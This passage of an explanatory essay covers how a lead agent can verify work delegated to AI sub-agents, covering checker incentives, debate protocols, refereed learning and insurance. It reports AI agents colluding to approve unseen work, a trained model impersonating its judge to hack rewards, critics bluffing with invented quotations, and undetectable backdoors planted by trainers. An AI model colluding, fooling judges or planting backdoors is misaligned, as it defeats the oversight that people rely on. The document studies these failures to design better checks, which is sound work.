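The work is correct 87% of the time, and the agents learn after each round whether their verdict matched the truth, so an agent that follows the rule is usually told it was wrong. A matching verdict earns 10 points, which means that accepting blindly earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. In an earlier study of this game with ten models, pairs of agents began accepting each other's unseen work in 93.6% of runs, although nobody had told them to cooperate against the rule. They gradually started doing so as the feedback built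 up in their memories.

Fining checkers for approving bad work isn't an easy fix. Suppose a verdict earns 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, with an extra fine, λ, for accepting faulty work. If the work is correct with probability p, rejecting unseen work pays better only when

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The fine must exceed about 11 points at 87% and 196 points at 99%. Better sub-agents therefore make it more tempting to approve work without checking it.

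Luo and colleagues instead trained a model with rewards that depended on whether it had seen the evidence. An agent with the full log gained a point for a correct verdict and lost one for a wrong verdict. Without the log, it got nothing for rejecting and lost a point for accepting, even if the work was correct. The share of rounds in which both agents accepted unseen work fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable drop in performance on their own tasks. The trained model still accepted work when it received the log, so it hadn't just learned to reject everything.

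A lead agent usually can't retrain a stranger's checker, but it can apply the same principle to payment. It can give the checker direct access to both data sets and pay for evidence of the check, such as the billing totals it computed, rather than for verdicts that match the final outcome. It can also keep checkers from sharing a long history, which reduced collusion in the earlier study. Agreement between checkers doesn't replace these precautions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that such agreement may come from hidden coordination.

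### Picking checkers for the migration

The easiest improvement is to give the checker a fresh context that contains the old data, the new data and the rules, but not the conversation in which the sub-agent did the work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate their own code and actions more favourably when these appear as their own earlier turn in a conversation. In a new session, a model's ratings ranked working code above faulty code 99% of the time, compared with 89% to 92% when it rated the code in the original conversation. Telling the model that it had written the code did not, by itself, cause the bias. Song found no significant benefit from a new session, so the effect's size probably depends on the task. A fresh context also can't remove blind spots that are part of the model, as the medical study shows.

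Another developer's model is worth trying next, provided it is good at checking. In Song's experiment, a lightweight model from another company did no better than the model that had written the material. The lead agent should also ask which model a checking service runs. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. The lead agent must then act on what the checker finds, but *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that lead agents may give more weight to who reported something than to the evidence.

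Checking work by a different method can avoid more shared errors than checking it with a different model. If the lead agent runs the billing program on both data sets, a wrong total will show up even if the new record looks plausible to a language model. Comparing the bills won't reveal a misread note that doesn't affect them, so a model should still read the notes. Asking one model several times helps less. Peng and colleagues found that three to five votes remove most of its random errors, but more votes can't correct an error the model makes every time.

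None of these choices guarantees that two checkers will miss different faults, so the lead agent should test whether they do. It can use planted errors, as it can when testing an AI judge. For example, it could give both checkers 100 migrations with realistic faults and 100 without, and record each verdict.

Suppose checker A catches 50 of the 100 faults. The value of adding checker B depends on how many of the other 50 it catches. If it catches 25 of them, and 5% of real migrations are faulty, B prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.25 × $400 = $5 per job, so it breaks even if each check costs $5. If it catches only five of them, adding it is worth $1 per job, even if it catches 50 faults in total, as A does. The lead agent would then do better to spend the money on another kind of check.

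## Work that the delegator cannot check

Planted errors show how well checkers find faults that somebody already knows how to demonstrate. They can't establish what Shi and Joo assume for the Operator protocol, that somebody can demonstrate any error at finite cost. A finite cost can exceed any bond a sub-agent could post, and some errors can't be demonstrated in time, or at all.

### Where the assumption fails

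An error in a migrated record can go unnoticed until the customer renews a contract eleven months later. The protocol returns the bond when the challenge window closes, so a checker who finds the error after that earns nothing for reporting it. Shi and Joo also write that challengers can dispute an AI model's behaviour after its release, but this works only if the developer still has a bond posted. For the migration, locking up $107 for a year instead of a week costs about $7.50 in interest at 7%, more than the sub-agent's $5 profit. A sub-agent with $1,000 could take only nine such jobs a year. The lead agent could return most of the bond after a week and hold $20 for the year, which costs $1.40 in interest, but $20 deters only small shortcuts.

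A successful challenge also can't undo some kinds of harm, such as the publication of the customers' addresses.

Omissions are harder to prove than Shi and Joo suggest when they write that challengers can profitably dispute any omission. A missing item is easy to show when there is a complete list to compare with, such as the old data set. But if a sub-agent audits a program and reports three security holes, a challenger has to search the program again to prove that it missed a fourth. If the search costs $2,000 and 5% of reports miss something, the bond has to exceed $40,000 for challengers to profit on average. Shi and Joo give the example of an agent that asks for a set of software libraries for forecasting. A challenger can always name a library that is missing, and somebody then has to decide whether it belonged in the set.

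No counterexample can refute a judgement, such as advice to expand into Spain. Even a later failure doesn't prove the advice was bad, because good advice sometimes turns out badly.

A sub-agent can hide some faults so well that no practical test finds them. Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved in 2022 that someone who trains a model for a customer can plant such a fault, called an undetectable backdoor. In a model that decides on loans, for example, the trainer could keep a secret key for making tiny changes to a rejected application that get it approved. In one version, the model behaves normally unless the fine details of the input contain a valid digital signature, which nobody can produce without the key. Someone who can only send inputs to the model can't feasibly find one that reveals the backdoor. In certain simple kinds of model, a backdoor can stay hidden even from an inspector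 who has all the parameters and training data.

The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and don't show that every large language model could hide a backdoor from a full inspection. But they do show that the lead agent can't count on some checker being able to find every error. A sub-agent that plants such a backdoor has almost no chance of losing its bond before somebody uses the key, however many checkers the lead agent hires. The lead agent can instead control the training. It can choose the data and random numbers itself, and use refereed delegation to confirm that the trainer followed the agreed steps.

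### Letting two agents argue

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way for a judge to rule on work that it couldn't assess alone. Two AI agents take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. An agent can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The agents learn by debating each other many times. According to Quanta Magazine, language models were too weak to try this in 2018, so the researchers relied on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment.

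OpenAI explains that when the full reasoning is too long to show a human, the debate can narrow to a claim simple enough to judge directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. A reviewing agent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The coding agent defends the function by tracing its calculation, and the reviewer objects to a step that uses an outside library. The coding agent cites the library's documentation, but the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number.

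Refereed delegation and debate narrow disputes in the same way, but only refereed delegation needs a computation that anyone can repeat exactly. Irving and his co-authors proved that debate lets a judge with little computing power decide problems far too hard for it to solve alone. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

A dishonest debater can exploit the limits of real debaters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) identifies obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to reach the right result. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a flaw, but neither can feasibly find it.

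A quick test can show that a 600-digit product of two large primes isn't prime, but no known method for ordinary computers finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater could claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into four ranges, and claim that each range contains no factor. One of these four claims is false, and the opponent has to say which, but can only guess. After each correct guess, the debater splits that range into four again. The opponent has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing correctly in all of the first five rounds.

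A judge could run the quick test here, but there may be no such test for a complex program or a business plan. A challenger in the Operator protocol could then lose a dispute even when it was sure the result was wrong, because it couldn't name the faulty step.

An earlier remedy required debaters to write out their whole argument in a form a human could check. For a program, this means documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which loses much of the saving that debate was meant to provide.

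### Prover-estimator debate

In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in June 2025, one agent, the prover, argues for an answer, and another, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw in a faulty argument.

1. The prover answers a question with yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or no, and the prover earns a small reward if it matches its own answer.
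2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities decides which subclaims count as true for scoring, and therefore whether the main claim holds. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The estimator gets the opposite.
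5. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the main claim of the next round.
6. When a claim is simple enough, the human judge rules on it, and the ruling replaces the random draw.

In the example with the 600-digit number, the estimator can give a 0% chance that the number is prime and a 100% chance that exactly one of the four subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 75% chance of being true. The estimator also has to specify how the subclaims are connected. If they were independent, the number would have a 32% chance of being prime, and the prover could exploit the contradiction.

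Suppose the prover picks a range and says that 75% is too low, and the judge can rule on that range. The prover gains 0.25 the three times out of four that it is right and loses 0.75 the one time that it is wrong. Its average gain is zero, and it can't do better without knowing where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can guarantee itself a minimum reward against any estimator if it can answer its own subclaims and its argument is stable. They also prove that for every dishonest prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward low, even if the argument is obfuscated. The estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover. If training reaches an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds to it, the prover's answers are almost always correct.

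Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a critic has to overturn a quarter of those studies to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs every one of its q subclaims, ρ is q, and the protocol has no advantage over checking randomly chosen subclaims. One example is the claim that all customer records are correct, although a program can check that claim. When a true argument is unstable, the protocol may reject it.

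The guarantee has other limits. The proven bound on the computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about 4,000 for four subclaims and a billion for ten. The proof uses the correct answers to build the estimator, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not how to find one. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the paper's original definition of stability.

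The most important limit for the lead agent is that the guarantee concerns average rewards over many debates and doesn't establish who is right in a particular one. The protocol is therefore a way to train honest agents, but a judge couldn't rely on it to decide what happens to a single $150 bond.

Training such agents may also be difficult. Guan and Hou (2026) tried it in *When Debate Fails* with Llama models of one to eight billion parameters, on questions about long texts. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover hardly changed during training. The larger models showed no clear progress either. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the main claim, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near 50%.

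Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn, but they don't think it refutes the theory. The models also struggled with the basic task, so the experiment can't show which problem was decisive. The debates were too short to test obfuscated arguments.

### Refereed learning

Sometimes the delegated work is a model whose accuracy is expensive to measure. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) describes a researcher who has to choose between two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking a single prediction can mean producing the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope. The researcher would need on the order of 10,000 such experiments to compare the models' error rates to within one percentage point.

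With their protocol, first published in October 2025, the researcher needs only one. Two powerful provers compete to convince the researcher, who doesn't know which of them is honest:

1. The provers help the researcher draw a random sample of the inputs on which the two models disagree. These inputs may be so rare that the researcher would never find them alone.
2. Both provers report the correct answer for every input in the sample.
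3. If their reports differ, the researcher does one experiment to settle one of the differences, and then accepts all the answers of the prover that was right.
4. The researcher chooses the model with fewer errors on the sample.

The sample is reliable only if the provers can't lie about how often the models disagree. One prover therefore states the total disagreement across all possible inputs and how much of it falls in each half of them. If the total is false, the figure for at least one half is also false, and the other prover identifies that half. They split that half in the same way and continue until a single input remains, which the researcher can check.

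If the better model is wrong on 2% of inputs and the researcher accepts a 10% margin, the protocol very probably chooses a model that is wrong on at most 2.2%. The guarantee is weaker when some errors are worse than others, and the chosen model's average loss can then be slightly more than three times that of the better one. The researcher would need the correct answers to almost all possible inputs to match the stronger guarantee with a single prover.

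The provers do most of the computation. In general, their work grows exponentially with the length of the input. There are about a million possible 20-bit inputs and more than 10³⁰ possible 100-bit inputs. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol with this kind of precision can avoid exponential work, assuming that certain well-known problems are as hard as computer scientists believe. However, the provers can work efficiently when each model depends on only a few known parts of the input.

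The provers do much less work if the researcher also accepts an extra error of one percentage point. They then run both models on roughly 10,000 inputs and do about 100 experiments, while the researcher still does at most one.

Refereed learning therefore helps when the truth takes a lot of resources to measure, but not when there is no agreed truth, as with the advice about Spain. Like refereed delegation, it also fails if both provers give the same wrong answer.

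### Experiments with weaker judges

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that, when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate didn't significantly improve on simply asking a weak AI judge. Newer experiments have had more mixed results.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In one version, the judge saw only the solver's defence of its answer. In the other, it also saw whether a critic based on the same strong model agreed. The last column shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1 score, in percentage points.

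| Strong model | Judge | Task | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Effect of the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

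The last two effects could easily be due to chance. In the other three cases, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two failures, the judges tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs of models, but the lead agent can test both conditions before using a critic. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

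Debate may be more useful during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. When the reward depended only on the judge's approval, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

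Training a critic alongside the solver raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed near that level. Training with the true answers reached 77.3%. Letting the solver reply to the criticism also helped when the judge was deliberately weakened.

However, the critic could also fool the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words largely prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and bluffed. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them.

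In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and choosing those the judge preferred. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, at a cost of about $500. On programming questions, choosing the solutions a weak judge preferred reduced accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the most persuasive criticisms as well brought no measurable gain. Replies helped on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on mathematical proofs in Lean. The main tests used only 28 questions, so they could have missed a small benefit from training the critic.

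Debate may help human judges more than AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), people and models chose between two statements about little-known scientific topics before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single expert, who might be defending the wrong answer, didn't help. Among AI judges in one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

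The human accuracy of 57.6% is encouraging but only slightly better than tossing a coin. Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, which is still too low to decide who loses a bond. Panels of AI judges didn't improve accuracy significantly. When similar judges discussed their answers, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In diverse panels, they switched more often when they were wrong.

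### Will errors become cheaper to expose?

Shi and Joo end their paper by predicting that, as language models become more intelligent, the cost of exposing an error will fall toward zero and the probability of detecting it will approach one. They use P_e for both this probability and the chance of an error, so testing the prediction requires separate symbols for the two.

Let e be the share of jobs with an error, D the chance that a check finds and proves it, and F the cost of the check. Checking pays if

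B > F / (eD)

Better models can change all three numbers. These hypothetical values show how much depends on D:

| Situation | F | e | D | Bond must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5 | 5% | 80% | $125 |
| Better models, errors easy to expose | $0.50 | 1% | 95% | $53 |
| Better models, remaining errors well hidden | $0.50 | 1% | 10% | $500 |

There is good evidence that checking improves as models become more capable. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the three pairs of models that benefited from a critic were also the most capable. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger judges were less biased. A small Qwen model changed its verdict 32% of the time when the order of two answers was reversed, compared with 12% to 15% for stronger MiniMax models. F has already fallen close to zero for mathematical proofs and other work that a program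 can check.

Stronger workers make errors that are harder to find. Elasky and colleagues summarise two studies of this problem. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise. Engels and colleagues (2025) tested oversight in four games and found that it succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) shows how an error can escape a careful reader. It examines solutions to science problems that reach the right answer by a shortcut, such as finding a number by repeatedly halving a range instead of doing the analysis the problem was meant to test. Every step in these solutions is correct, so a program that looked for wrong steps detected shortcuts poorly, and only about 42% of the solutions it flagged were real shortcuts. AI judges tended to miss shortcuts on problems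 they couldn't solve themselves.

In an open market, a challenger can usually run a model as strong as the sub-agent's, so the judge may be more likely to fail than the challenger. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when trained to do so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the weaker judge of the truth. Shi and Joo's assumption requires both skills, because a challenger that detects an error but can't persuade the judge loses its deposit. Using the strongest model as the judge would help, but it may miss the same errors as the sub-agent.

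The forecast is plausible for code, data and proofs, where examining the result can reveal its faults, but it is wrong as a general claim. A more intelligent checker can't observe next year's contract renewals or prove that a sub-agent kept no copy of the customers' addresses. It also can't detect a well-made backdoor unless it breaks the cryptography that hides it. Shi and Joo also claim that the range of suitable tasks will grow "super-linearly", but no measurement supports this.

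### Protection without proof

When nobody can expose an error, the lead agent has to limit what the error can cost. If delegating saves S, and a hidden fault occurs with probability f and causes a loss L, delegation pays only when

fL < S

Delegating the migration saves $30 of the $80 it would cost the lead agent to do it alone. If there is a 10% chance of a fault that no check would find, delegating is worthwhile only if the possible loss is below $300. The lead agent can reduce that loss by giving each sub-agent only some of the records. For other jobs, it can grant read-only access or set a spending limit.

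The lead agent can also delay steps that it can't reverse, such as deleting the old data after a migration. Suppose 5% of migrations have hidden faults, 90% of these appear within a year, and the old data lets the agent repair the damage for $80 instead of losing $400. Keeping the old data for a year then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × $320 = $14.40 per job, more than the $2 cost of storage. After a payroll import, waiting a day before paying gives employees time to notice a wrong figure. Delay doesn't help with a leak, because the harm starts as soon as the sub-agent copies the data.

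Insurance suits losses that are rare but too large for the lead agent's owner to bear. An insurer can cover these losses without finding the fault in advance, but it needs to know how often they occur. New kinds of work have no record of past losses, and one backdoored model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Insurers will therefore charge more or exclude some losses.

A lead agent can also use the premium to decide whether to delegate. If a job has a 1% chance of causing a $40,000 loss, a fair premium is at least $400. An agent that would save only $30 by delegating the job should not do so unless it can reduce the loss. It may still be able to delegate part of the work. For example, it could pay a stranger to convert the loan applications into a standard format, since a program can check the conversion, and train the approval model itself.
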